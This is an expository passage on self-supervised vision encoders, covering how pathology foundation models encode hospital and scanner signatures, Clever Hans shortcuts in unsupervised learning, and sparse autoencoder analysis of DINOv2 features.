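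In uncharted cortex, nobody knows the right number of clusters. Schiffer and colleagues tried five ways of choosing it from the data, considering up to 20 clusters. The silhouette score is one of them. The Calinski–Harabasz index for $k$ clusters of $n$ points is

$$\mathrm{CH} = \frac{B/(k-1)}{W/(n-k)}$$

where $W$ is the k-means cost and $B$ is the rest of the total squared distance from the overall mean. The Davies–Bouldin index compares the spread of each cluster with its distance from the cluster it is hardest to tell apart from, so lower is better. The gap statistic asks how much lower the k-means cost is than it would be for evenly spread points. Bootstrap stability measures how far the clusters stay the same when the analyst resamples the data.

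The five methods disagreed on the number of clusters, and their choices varied between brains and regions. Data with no clusters can produce such disagreement. Suppose $n = 1{,}000$ points lie evenly along a line. k-means cuts the line into $k$ equal pieces, which divides the within-cluster sum of squares by $k^2$, so the Calinski–Harabasz index is approximately $(k+1)(n-k)$.

| Criterion | 2 clusters | 20 clusters | Choice |
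|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score | 0.63 | 0.53 | 2 |
| Calinski–Harabasz index | 2,994 | 20,580 | 20 |
| Davies–Bouldin index | 0.50 | 0.50 | no preference |

The silhouette score is highest for the smallest number of clusters, and the Calinski–Harabasz index is highest for the largest. A silhouette score of 0.63 could easily be mistaken for evidence of two real groups. The gap statistic would show no number of clusters to be better than another, because the points are as evenly spread as its reference data.

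Disagreement between the criteria doesn't prove that the cortex varies continuously, because the criteria could also disagree if areas contain smaller areas, which would make several numbers reasonable. Schiffer and colleagues mention both explanations. Their loss is a third possible reason, because it favours features that change smoothly across the cortex even where the tissue has a border.

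## Pathology models that group tissue by hospital

CytoNet's features grouped patches by individual brain, which could reflect either anatomy or laboratory processing. The two are easier to separate in cancer pathology, because each hospital processes tissue from many patients and researchers can scan the same slide on several scanners. Many pathology encoders group tissue by hospital more strongly than by disease, and much of that grouping comes from how laboratories prepare and scan the slides.

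### How a slide gets a hospital signature

To make a slide, a laboratory preserves a piece of tissue, cuts a thin section from it, stains the section (usually with purple and pink dyes) and scans it. Laboratories differ at every step. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, show patches from Camelyon, a collection of lymph node slides from breast cancer patients. The patches from a hospital in Utrecht are markedly more purple than those from one in Nijmegen.

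Nothing in a self-supervised objective makes an encoder ignore differences between hospitals. Two crops of one patch share the same stain, section thickness and scanner sharpness, so an encoder can use all of these to match the crops. In a contrastive batch drawn equally from 50 hospitals, recognising the hospital would rule out 98% of the wrong partners. Most pathology encoders use DINOv2's method instead, but grouping images by hospital suits that objective too, because the hospital is the same for every crop of an image and varies across the collection.

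Training pushes the encoder to discard a hospital's signature only if the image alterations change that signature. Colour distortion, for example, changes the hue of a tissue section but not its thickness. Virchow2, which trained with alterations adapted to pathology, is among the encoders least affected by hospital differences. But it also trained on 3.1 million slides, so the alterations may not be the reason.

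### Identifying the hospital from the features

In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested nine pathology encoders for batch effects, which are systematic technical differences between groups of samples. They used lung cancer slides from five sites, along with CAMELYON16, the part of Camelyon from Utrecht and Nijmegen. They took about 50,000 patches from each site and trained classifiers to predict the site from the frozen features. No patient appeared in both the training and test data.

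On the lung slides, linear probes identified the hospital with over 90% accuracy for most encoders, compared with 20% for guessing. On CAMELYON16 they were almost perfect. Kömen and colleagues tried two standard methods of stain normalisation, which adjust each patch's colours to match a reference. Linear-probe accuracy fell, but for most encoders it stayed above 80% on the lung slides and above 97% on CAMELYON16. The hospital signature therefore involves more than overall colour. Nearest-neighbour accuracy fell further, which suggests that normalisation removes the most prominent part of the signature and leaves subtler parts that a linear probe can still detect.

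These scores don't show that pathology training produced the signature, because Kömen and colleagues tested no untrained or non-medical encoder. Grisi and colleagues included a version of DINOv2 trained on ordinary photographs. On Camelyon, its nearest neighbours identified the hospital with 91% accuracy, compared with 91% to nearly 100% for 20 pathology encoders. The signature is evidently visible enough that an encoder can represent it without training on tissue.

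### Training sets in which cancer and hospital coincide

A signature that a probe can decode does harm only if a diagnostic classifier relies on it. To test this, Kömen and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish cancerous from normal patches in CAMELYON16. Each training set had 15,000 patches of each kind, but they varied the mix of hospitals. In the balanced set, both hospitals supplied equal numbers of each kind. In the most skewed set, all the cancerous patches came from Nijmegen and all the normal ones from Utrecht. The test set always had cancerous patches from Utrecht and normal ones from Nijmegen.

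The probes' accuracy was above 90% after balanced training but fell below 50% after the most imbalanced training. Guessing would give 50%, so these probes must have learned to recognise the hospital. Accuracy had already dropped substantially when five sixths of the cancerous patches came from one hospital, an imbalance that could easily occur in practice. Stain normalisation helped, but accuracy in the most imbalanced case stayed below 50%.

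The reason is the same as in the dog example from the start. Suppose the first number in a feature vector is +5 for Nijmegen and −5 for Utrecht, and the second is +1 for cancer and −1 for normal tissue. In the extreme training set, every cancerous patch is from Nijmegen, at (5, 1), and every normal one is from Utrecht, at (−5, −1). Either number alone would separate them, but the linear classifier with the widest margin uses both, weighted 5 to 1. The test set reverses the pairing. A cancerous patch from Utrecht, at (−5, 1), scores 5 × (−5) + 1 × 1 = −24, so the classifier labels it normal, and it gets every other test patch wrong too. If the two sizes were swapped, a classifier trained the same way would get every test patch right.

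The size of the signature relative to the biology therefore matters more than whether a probe can decode it. This may be why Virchow and UNI held up better than older encoders on the moderately skewed sets, even though the hospital was generally easier to decode from newer encoders. (Whether the encoder's own later layers use the hospital is a separate question.)

The accuracies are uncertain because the test patches came from only four slides, but later work on more data found the same kind of error. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in that work, one model confidently classified a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue.

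### From distances to a robustness index

Kömen and colleagues also measured distances in feature space. They took one cancerous patch from CAMELYON16 as a reference and compared it with patches from the same slide, from other slides at the same hospital and from the other hospital in the dataset. Half of the patches in each group were cancerous. In all four encoders they examined, cancerous patches from the other hospital were about as far from the reference as normal patches from the same hospital. Because they used only one reference patch, this result illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

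de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined the neighbours of 2,000 patches, covering five cancer types from five centres. They counted how many of each patch's 50 nearest neighbours had the same cancer type and how many came from the same centre, and divided the first total by the second. They called the result the robustness index. Of the ten main encoders they tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1.

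When a nearest-neighbour vote using Phikon-v2 misclassified a patch, over 95% of the closest neighbours responsible for the error came from the patch's own centre. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of these neighbours would come from there.

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, replaced this ratio with a different index as part of PathoROB, a public benchmark of 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. Nature Communications published the study in June 2026. The new index ignores neighbours that share both the patch's class and its hospital, because either could explain why they are close. It also ignores neighbours that share neither. For each patch $i$, let $SO_i$ be the number of neighbours with the same class from other hospitals, and $OS_i$ the number with another class from the same hospital. The index is

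$$RI = \frac{\sum_i SO_i}{\sum_i (SO_i + OS_i)}$$

and always lies between 0 and 1. If the neighbours include 12 same-class patches from other hospitals and 8 other-class patches from the same hospital, the index is 12/20, or 0.6.

The 2025 ratio gives a very different number for the same neighbours. Suppose there are 50 neighbours, and the other 30 share both class and hospital. The ratio counts those 30 in both the numerator and the denominator, so it is (30 + 12)/(30 + 8), or about 1.11. The definition also varies between papers. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) uses the ratio with 25 neighbours instead of 50, and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, introduces his own measure under the same name.

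The PathoROB team tested 20 encoders and found weaknesses in all of them. BIFOLD reports that the hospital could be predicted from the features with 88–98% accuracy. The best results came from larger encoders trained on more varied data and from encoders that also learned from text. Grisi and colleagues calculated the new index for their own set of 20 encoders on three of PathoROB's collections. The table lists some of their results beside the older ratios from de Jong and colleagues.

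| Encoder | 2025 ratio | Index, Camelyon | Index, four cancers | Index, oesophagus | Share of Camelyon patches counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 31% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 13% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 10% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 17% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 17% |
| DINOv2 (photographs) | not tested | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 68% |

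An encoder's score depends heavily on the collection. Phikon-v2 scores very poorly on Camelyon but tolerably on oesophageal tissue. The chance baseline also differs between collections. Camelyon has two classes and two hospitals, so neighbours picked at random would give an index of 0.5. The oesophagus collection has six classes from three sources, in equal numbers. Each patch therefore has two groups of the same class from other sources and five groups of other classes from its own source, so random neighbours would give 2/7, or about 0.29.

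### What the index leaves out

The last column of the table points to a more serious problem, which Grisi and colleagues raised in July 2026. A patch counts towards the index only if at least one of its nearest neighbours is of a type the index uses. PathoROB sets the number of neighbours to the value that best predicts the biological class, which on Camelyon was only 11. Between 86% and 93% of those neighbours shared both class and hospital with the patch, so the index did not use them. The nearest neighbour it could use was typically about 149th in the ranking. As a result, fewer than half of the patches counted for every pathology encoder, and different patches counted for different encoders.

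The index also ignores how far away the neighbours are, and it gives no score for individual patches. Grisi and colleagues propose a margin, CRoMa, that has none of these problems. For each patch, it uses the average distance $d_{SO}$ to the five nearest patches of the same class from other hospitals, and the average distance $d_{OS}$ to the five nearest patches of another class from the same hospital:

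$$\text{CRoMa} = \frac{d_{OS}-d_{SO}}{d_{OS}+d_{SO}}$$

If these distances are 0.3 and 0.2, the margin is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. A negative margin means the hospital matters more than the class in that part of feature space.

On Camelyon, the median margin was positive for 13 of the 20 pathology encoders. Virchow2 tied for the highest median, at 0.20, but 13% of its patches had a margin of zero or below. Hibou-L had the lowest median, at −0.44, and 99% of its patches had a margin of zero or below. Eleven of the pathology encoders had a lower median than DINOv2, which was trained on photographs, so training on tissue had apparently made the hospital more prominent relative to cancer in those encoders. Only seven encoders fell below DINOv2 on oesophageal tissue, and only one did on the collection of four cancers.

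The criticism matters more for individual patches than for ranking encoders. On Camelyon, the two measures ranked the encoders in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.95). Both rankings were nearly the reverse of a ranking by how accurately nearest neighbours identified the hospital, so someone who only wants to choose an encoder could use that simpler test.

Grisi and colleagues also repeated the experiment with skewed training sets, using many more slides and 20 random samples per encoder. Encoders with higher margins lost less accuracy as cancer and hospital became more closely linked in the training data, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.93 on the three collections. The original index predicted the losses about as well. For patches from hospitals absent from the training data, the correlations with the margin were lower (0.64 to 0.85), probably because those hospitals also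 differ in other ways.

### When hospitals differ because their patients do

Hospitals treat different patients, but all these measures count any difference between hospitals as a technical flaw. In 2024, Kömen and colleagues chose lung slides from patients with similar clinical records, yet 11 of the 38 patients from one site had stage IIIB cancer, compared with 3 of 44 at another site and none at the other three. They acknowledge that some of the hospital signature may reflect unknown biological differences that an encoder should preserve.

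Such differences could also lower the robustness index unfairly. Suppose one hospital mostly sees aggressive tumours and another mostly sees slow-growing ones, and the benchmark labels both simply as tumour. An encoder that distinguished the two kinds would place the hospitals' tumour images further apart. Each image would then have fewer same-class neighbours from the other hospital, which would lower the encoder's score even though it had captured a real difference between the tumours.

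Experiments that keep the tissue the same avoid this problem. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, used SCORPION, a public set of 480 tissue samples, each imaged on five scanners. Any difference between two scans of one sample must be technical. Given a patch from one scanner, an encoder had to find its matches from the other scanners among many similar patches. H-Optimus-0, a large pathology encoder, had a mean average precision of about 0.91, where 1 means the true matches always rank first. So the encoder found most matches, but scanner differences alone caused some errors.

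A second collection, PLISM, contains neighbouring sections of the same tissue, prepared with 13 stains and imaged on seven scanners. When Filiot and colleagues plotted H-Optimus-0's features for one stain, the points from each scanner formed a similar shape in a different place, as if each scanner had added a nearly constant offset.

Their analysis of Camelyon slides from five Dutch hospitals also suggests that the scanner has a large effect. On a plot of Phikon-v2's principal components, three hospitals that used the same scanner model merged into one cloud, while the two with other scanners formed their own. Differences between patients would not obviously explain why those three merged. De Jong and colleagues had seen almost perfect grouping by centre for Phikon-v2 on a t-SNE plot, which can exaggerate groups. Filiot and colleagues checked this grouping by running k-means on the full feature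 vectors. The adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement between groupings, was 0.46 between the clusters and the hospitals and 0.00 between the clusters and the presence of cancer.

Matching the patients is a weaker control. Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, used breast cancer slides from four hospitals, all from white women aged 60 to 79. A small neural network trained on UNI2-h's features still identified the hospital 79% of the time. Differences in race, sex or broad age group can't explain this result, but differences in tumour stage or grade could. The evidence as a whole strongly supports a large technical component, but none of these studies measured how much of a typical hospital signature is biological.

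### Removing the signature

Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv fine-tuned ten pathology encoders to make them less sensitive to staining and scanning. The average robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 improved most, from 0.47 to 0.81, while the older Phikon reached only 0.63. (Their starting scores differ slightly from those of Grisi and colleagues, perhaps because they added the average of the patch tokens to each feature vector.) After fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's k-means clusters had an agreement score of 0.67 with the presence of cancer and 0.01 with the hospital, although the fine-tuning used no data from any of the five hospitals.

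An encoder could score well on the index by discarding useful detail along with the signature, so performance on other tasks also matters. After fine-tuning, the average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. A few encoders got slightly worse on individual benchmarks. These results suggest that most of what fine-tuning removed was not useful for diagnosis. The paper's main text doesn't explain the fine-tuning method, so other groups can test the two models that Waiv released but can't easily judge why they work.

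Zhang left the encoder unchanged and trained a small network to transform its features, along with a disease classifier and a hospital classifier that use the transformed features. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the hospital classifier's training signal before it reaches the network, so the network learns to make the hospital harder to identify. For UNI2-h, the hospital classifier's AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking) fell from 0.96 to 0.51, while disease accuracy stayed at 92%. For Phikon-v2, the AUC fell only from 0.99 to 0.76.

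An AUC of 0.51 shows only that one classifier failed. Zhang doesn't say whether that classifier was trained after the removal, as was done in the amnesic probing experiments on BERT.

Batch correction adjusts the features by a formula. Its simplest form subtracts each hospital's average feature vector, which would exactly remove a constant offset like the one Filiot and colleagues' plot suggests. But it works properly only if the hospitals have similar patients. Suppose a feature is +1 for cancer and −1 for normal tissue, plus an offset for the hospital. If cancer makes up 90% of the patches from hospital A and 10% of those from hospital B, subtracting the averages removes the offsets, but it also lowers the feature by 0.8 for every patch from A and raises it by 0.8 for every patch from B.

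| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancerous patches after correction | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Normal patches after correction | −1.8 | −0.2 |

A cancerous patch from A is now 0.4 away from B's normal patches and 1.6 away from B's cancerous ones. The correction removed a real difference between the hospitals' patients along with the technical one. For similar reasons, De Jong and colleagues doubted that anyone could remove the signature afterwards without bias. The PathoROB study found that repairs applied after training considerably reduced diagnostic errors but didn't eliminate them.

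Filiot and colleagues argue that correcting the final features can't be enough. In their fine-tuned H-Optimus-0, features from a given layer matched patches across scanners about as well as those from eight layers later in the original model. This shows that fine-tuning changed the encoder throughout, but they didn't test a simple correction on the same task, and one could have done nearly as well.

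Smaller fixes may be enough for some uses. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on with strong image alterations and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the features. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports controlled tests on soft tissue tumours in which several recent encoders performed well with new stains and scanners, particularly when the classifier's training data included a few slides with varied staining.

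### Irrelevant features outside pathology

The robustness index and CRoMa can only detect a confounder that someone has recorded, such as the hospital. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for irrelevant features without using such records. The title refers to a horse that appeared to understand spoken questions but was responding to the questioners' facial expressions, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts.

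The BiLRP method starts from the dot product of two images' feature vectors, which measures how similarly the encoder represents them. It traces this number back through the network and divides it among pairs of regions, one from each image, to show which parts of the images account for their similarity.

They first applied it to PubMedCLIP, an encoder trained on medical images and their captions, using chest X-rays. Two X-rays from COVID-19 patients had similar features largely because both contained printed text. A classifier trained on these features was right 88.6% of the time, averaged over patients with and without the disease. But all the COVID-19 cases came from a small collection with many sources, and most of the other X-rays came from a single large collection, much as cancer and hospital coincided in the skewed training sets. Within the small collection, the classifier had an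 accuracy of 75.2% and wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19.

Encoders for everyday photographs had similar problems that varied with their training method. CLIP, trained to match images with text, relied partly on a printed logo to relate two pictures of garbage trucks. When Kauffmann and colleagues inserted a logo into every truck picture, CLIP's accuracy at naming the type of truck fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, while SimCLR's barely changed, from 74.8% to 74.5%.

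In photographs of fish, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, a related method, responded mainly to the people in the pictures. On a balanced set of photographs that all included people, accuracy at naming the fish fell by 3.6 points for SimCLR and 7.5 for Barlow Twins. A supervised network lost 2.0 points, so some of the drop is probably because the pictures were harder. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the effect to cropping. A person in the middle of a photograph appears in most crops of it, so the models can reliably match the crops by the person.

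They conclude that these failures come more from the learning method than from the data. The contrast between CLIP and SimCLR only partly supports this, because the two models also trained on different images. The conclusion does fit the pathology results, where encoders that had all trained on huge slide collections differed widely in how strongly they represented which hospital a slide came from.

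Kauffmann and colleagues repaired CLIP without retraining it by removing the channels in an early layer that responded most to text, which returned accuracy on the trucks with logos to 85.0%. They also found that a change that improves the images can make a model perform worse. PatchCore, which detects manufacturing defects by comparing frozen features with those of flawless products, had an F1 score of 0.92. The score fell to 0.85 after a switch to a better method of shrinking the photographs. Blurring the images slightly before they entered the network, which removes fine detail that depends on the shrinking method, raised the score to 0.97 with the old method and 0.96 with the new one.

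## Finding and naming individual features in DINOv2

A probe can only test for a property that someone has thought to label, such as depth or the hospital an image came from. To find out what else an encoder represents, researchers split its feature vectors into simpler parts without using labels, then name each part by looking at the images in which it is strongest. They usually split the vectors with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the encoder's frozen features. One such study split DINOv2's tokens into parts drawn from a set of 32,000. It is still unclear how many of these parts are present in DINOv2 and how many the method creates.

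### More features than dimensions

SAEs assume superposition, in which a feature vector is a sum of directions for more properties than it has dimensions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe two further assumptions: the amount of each property is never negative, and for most properties it is 0. An SAE tries to recover the directions and the amounts from many examples of a feature vector $x$:

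$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the learned directions, which together form a dictionary, and $z$ gives the coefficient of each. Researchers call a direction together with its coefficients a feature. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

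The second term is $\lambda$ times the sum of the coefficients, so it penalises explanations that use many features. A common variant, the TopK SAE, has no such penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients.

Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers but represents three properties: a beagle, a sofa and a lawn. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, at $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$, and the SAE uses these directions in both of its layers, without biases. A photograph with only a beagle has the vector $(1, 0)$. Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0, so only the beagle feature is active and the SAE reconstructs the vector exactly.

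A beagle on a sofa has the vector $(0.5, 0.87)$, with dot products of 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The SAE finds the right two properties but at half their strength. If all three properties are present, their vectors sum to $(0, 0)$, which is also the vector when none are present. Superposition therefore works only if few properties occur together.

### A dictionary for DINOv2

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained an SAE on the mid-sized DINOv2 model, using 1.4 million ImageNet images. DINOv2 turns each image into 261 tokens (256 patch tokens, a class token and four extra tokens called registers), each a vector of 768 numbers. The SAE's dictionary has 32,000 features, of which about eight are active in each token. The SAE is archetypal, meaning that each feature's direction must be a weighted average of real token vectors, which the researchers approximated with 128,000 k-means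 centres. The reconstructions explained over 88% of the variance.

They then asked which features matter for three tasks. A linear probe with weights $w$ gives a token the score

$$w\cdot x \approx \sum_j z_j\,(w\cdot d_j)$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$. The feature's average contribution is therefore its average coefficient times $w\cdot d_j$. This shows which features a researcher's probe relies on, but not which ones DINOv2's own layers use.

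For several ImageNet classes, one of the three most important features was active almost everywhere except on the object. A feature for rabbits, for example, was active around the rabbit but stopped being active when the researchers removed the rabbit from the picture, so it wasn't just detecting grass. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" features and interpret them as a learned negation, meaning that the object is in the picture but not at that location. A simpler possible explanation is that attention mixes information across the image, so a background token can encode that there is a rabbit somewhere without any logic of negation.

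Under either explanation, a heat map of the feature would wrongly suggest that the classifier relies on the background. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that looking at the images that activate a feature most strongly works only if the feature responds to something in one place.

For segmentation, the 50 most important features all followed the outlines of objects. The directions of the top segmentation features were also more similar to one another than those of randomly chosen features, and they varied along fewer dimensions. Both comparisons used the full feature space, so they don't depend on a plot.

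To study the features most relevant to depth, the researchers removed particular cues from images, such as by blurring shadows away, and recorded how the features responded. The responses formed three groups on a UMAP plot, which the researchers linked to perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture. However, UMAP can exaggerate groups, and Fel and colleagues write in a later summary that most of these features responded to a mixture of cues. There is good evidence that DINOv2's features respond to familiar depth cues, but weaker evidence that they fall into three groups.

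### Directions or landmarks

Fel and colleagues found that the dictionary's directions were more alike than random ones and concentrated in fewer dimensions, whereas they would be nearly at right angles to one another if DINOv2 packed its features as efficiently as possible. Some pairs were nearly opposite, such as the features for white shirts and black shirts. An SAE's coefficients can't be negative, so it needs two features to represent one axis from white to black, and each such pair may be a single property that the method has split in two. Three features were active across the whole dataset and indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom.

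The method may also explain some of the similarity between directions. Fel and colleagues point out that an SAE lowers its error most by placing directions where the tokens vary most. Averages of real tokens also share whatever all the tokens have in common. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that k-means centres of DINOv2 tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.30, which fell to about 0 once they subtracted the overall mean.

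Fel and colleagues conclude that sparse directions are an incomplete description and propose an alternative, the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It treats a token as a sum of a few weighted averages, each taken over its own group of landmark points:

$$x = \sum_{i\in S}\;\sum_{j\in T_i} z_{ij}\,a_j, \qquad z_{ij}\ge 0, \quad \sum_{j\in T_i} z_{ij} = 1$$

Here $T_i$ is a group of landmarks $a_j$, and $S$ contains the few groups in use. A token might be close to "rabbit" among the animals, "brown" among the colours and "fluffy" among the textures. With sparse directions, a token can always become more rabbit-like by moving further along the rabbit direction, but the weights in a group of landmarks must add up to 1, so a token can't move past the rabbit landmark.

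The idea comes from attention, in which each head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer sums the outputs of its heads. Fel and colleagues prove that the result has the form above, but their proof covers only the attention step, not the nonlinear network in each layer. They also suggest that DINOv2's loss encourages landmarks, because it compares tokens with 128,000 learned prototypes. If so, the landmarks could partly result from the loss, as clusters can.

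They describe their experimental evidence as preliminary. Straight lines between two tokens quickly left the region where real tokens lie. Paths through a chain of neighbouring tokens stayed close to it, but this was almost guaranteed because each step runs between real tokens. A sum of convex regions is also convex, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. The straight-line result therefore fits the hypothesis only if the two tokens use different groups of landmarks or if real tokens fill only part of that convex region.

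In another test, weighted averages of just ten landmarks per image reconstructed each image's tokens better than an SAE did. This is less surprising because the method chose new landmarks for every image, and the tokens of a single image vary along only a few main directions.

Even if the hypothesis is right, the tokens alone don't determine the groups. A regular hexagon, for example, is the sum of two opposite triangles and also of three line segments. Fel and colleagues therefore recommend using attention weights and earlier layers to work out which groups the model combines.

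### Long patch vectors and register tokens

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found that around 2% of patch tokens in large DINOv2 models had vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These high-norm tokens were mostly in uniform areas, such as a plain background, where neighbouring patches contain much the same information. Probes recovered a patch's position and pixels less accurately from these tokens than from ordinary ones, but identified the category of the whole image more accurately. The model had apparently reused the tokens of redundant patches to store information about the whole image.

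Darcet and colleagues remedied this by adding registers, which are learned tokens that don't correspond to any patch, like the class token. The registers are discarded after the last layer. In models trained with them, the long patch vectors disappeared and the registers took over their role.

In a DINOv2 model without registers, someone could easily mistake an unusually long vector in a patch of sky for a description of the sky. Such vectors can also distort the dictionary an SAE learns, because the SAE minimises squared error. If 2% of the tokens are ten times as long as the rest, they account for about two thirds of the total squared length, so training would mostly fit those tokens.

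Fel and colleagues avoided this by using a model with registers. They found hundreds of features that were active only in the registers and seemed to represent properties of the whole picture, including lighting, motion blur and wide-angle distortion. Only one feature was active solely in the class token. It was active in every image, so it probably identifies the token and carries no information about the picture.

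### Whether people can understand the features

Fel and colleagues named features by inspecting images themselves. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested whether other people could understand such features. They trained TopK SAEs on six vision transformers: DINOv2, DINOv3, two models trained with labels, and two trained on images paired with text (CLIP and SigLIP). For each of 559 ImageNet images, they chose the three features that contributed most to a linear classifier's prediction, which gave about 6,000 different features across the six models.

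Participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, along with heat maps of the photographs. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new image. Others described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis used 13,400 responses from the 377 people who passed the quality checks.

A click score of 50 is chance, and 100 is the maximum. Plausibility is how similar a CLIP model rates a description to the relevant parts of the nine photographs, where chance is 0.19. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

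| Model | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, small | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised, mid-sized | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The last four models, all mid-sized, scored below the supervised model of that size on the first three measures. People located DINOv2's features least accurately and agreed about them least, yet were most confident about them, so feeling sure of a feature's name is poor evidence that the name is right.

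The lead over the small supervised model is less certain. When Colin and colleagues rescored the clicks with another kind of heat map, DINOv3 and CLIP overtook it, while the mid-sized supervised model stayed first. The choice of features may also have favoured the supervised models. People invented ImageNet's categories, so a network trained on human labels may well have features that are easier to name.

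Colin and colleagues argue that the gap does not result from greater capability. None of the three measures correlated significantly with performance at classification, segmentation or grouping patches by object. But with six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 to be significant. The correlations with classification and segmentation were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, so the data don't rule out a trade-off.

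Comparisons between particular models support the argument better. DINOv2 and SigLIP are about as accurate as CLIP on ImageNet, yet their click scores are about 8 points lower. DINOv3 is one of the most capable of the six models, and its click score is almost 9 points higher than DINOv2's.

People better understood features whose activity was concentrated in a small part of the image. Across the six models, this concentration had a correlation of 0.91 with the click score and 0.99 with plausibility. This could explain DINOv3's advantage over DINOv2, since Gram anchoring helps keep DINOv3's patch tokens tied to their own locations. But the two models differ in many other ways, so isolating the effect of Gram anchoring would require training the same model with and without it.

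### How the dictionary affects which features appear

In the three-property example, suppose that beagles often lie on sofas. Describing a photograph of a beagle on a sofa with separate beagle and sofa features takes two coefficients of 1, so the penalty is $2\lambda$. If the dictionary has room for a fourth direction, at $(0.5, 0.87)$, a single coefficient of 1 gives the same vector and the penalty is $\lambda$. Training then favours a "beagle on a sofa" feature. The feature would be easy to name, but the encoder has no separate direction for it. Whether it appears depends on the size of the dictionary and the penalty.

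The random starting point, or seed, matters as well. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five SAEs from different seeds on the same layer and matched their features by direction. Li then removed a feature from the tokens, ran the encoder's remaining layers and recorded the change in output, $\delta$. Removing the matching feature from another SAE gave a second change, $\delta'$. The pair passed if

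$$\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2} \le 0.25$$

with sums over a set of images. A second change in the same direction but half as large would just pass.

| Model and layer | Features in the dictionary | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |

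Halving the dictionary raised the share of reproducible features at layer 11 of DINOv2 from 41% to 70%, so a larger dictionary gives more features, but another run would reproduce a smaller share of them. At layer 6, only 8% of the sampled features had a passing match in all four other SAEs. These figures may be lower than is typical for DINOv2 dictionaries, because Li trained each SAE on only 4,000 images.

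Other tests give higher figures for stability. Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE for each model and counted a feature as stable if its cosine similarity with some feature in the new dictionary was above 0.5. By this lenient measure, 84% of DINOv2's features were stable, the highest share of the six models, even though people located DINOv2's features least accurately. Using only the stable features changed the click scores by at most 3.3 points and left both supervised models ahead, so the main result doesn't depend on features found in only one training run.

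Fel and colleagues chose the archetypal SAE because earlier work had found its features more stable. Brzozowski and Chung dispute that finding. They point out that in the earlier comparison, the archetypal SAEs all began training with the same dictionary, made from the same k-means centres, whereas the ordinary SAEs began with different dictionaries. They repeated the comparison on DINOv2 tokens from photographs of rabbits, measuring the distance between the dictionaries of two runs (0 if identical). The distance was 0.433 for ordinary SAEs with different starts, 0.243 for archetypal SAEs and 0.068 for ordinary SAEs that started from the same centres. The shared start could therefore explain the stability without the archetypal constraint.

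The test covered one class of images and one group of settings. Fel and colleagues say their 32,000-feature dictionary started from random values, so it may not have had this advantage. In that case, the earlier evidence of stability doesn't apply to it.

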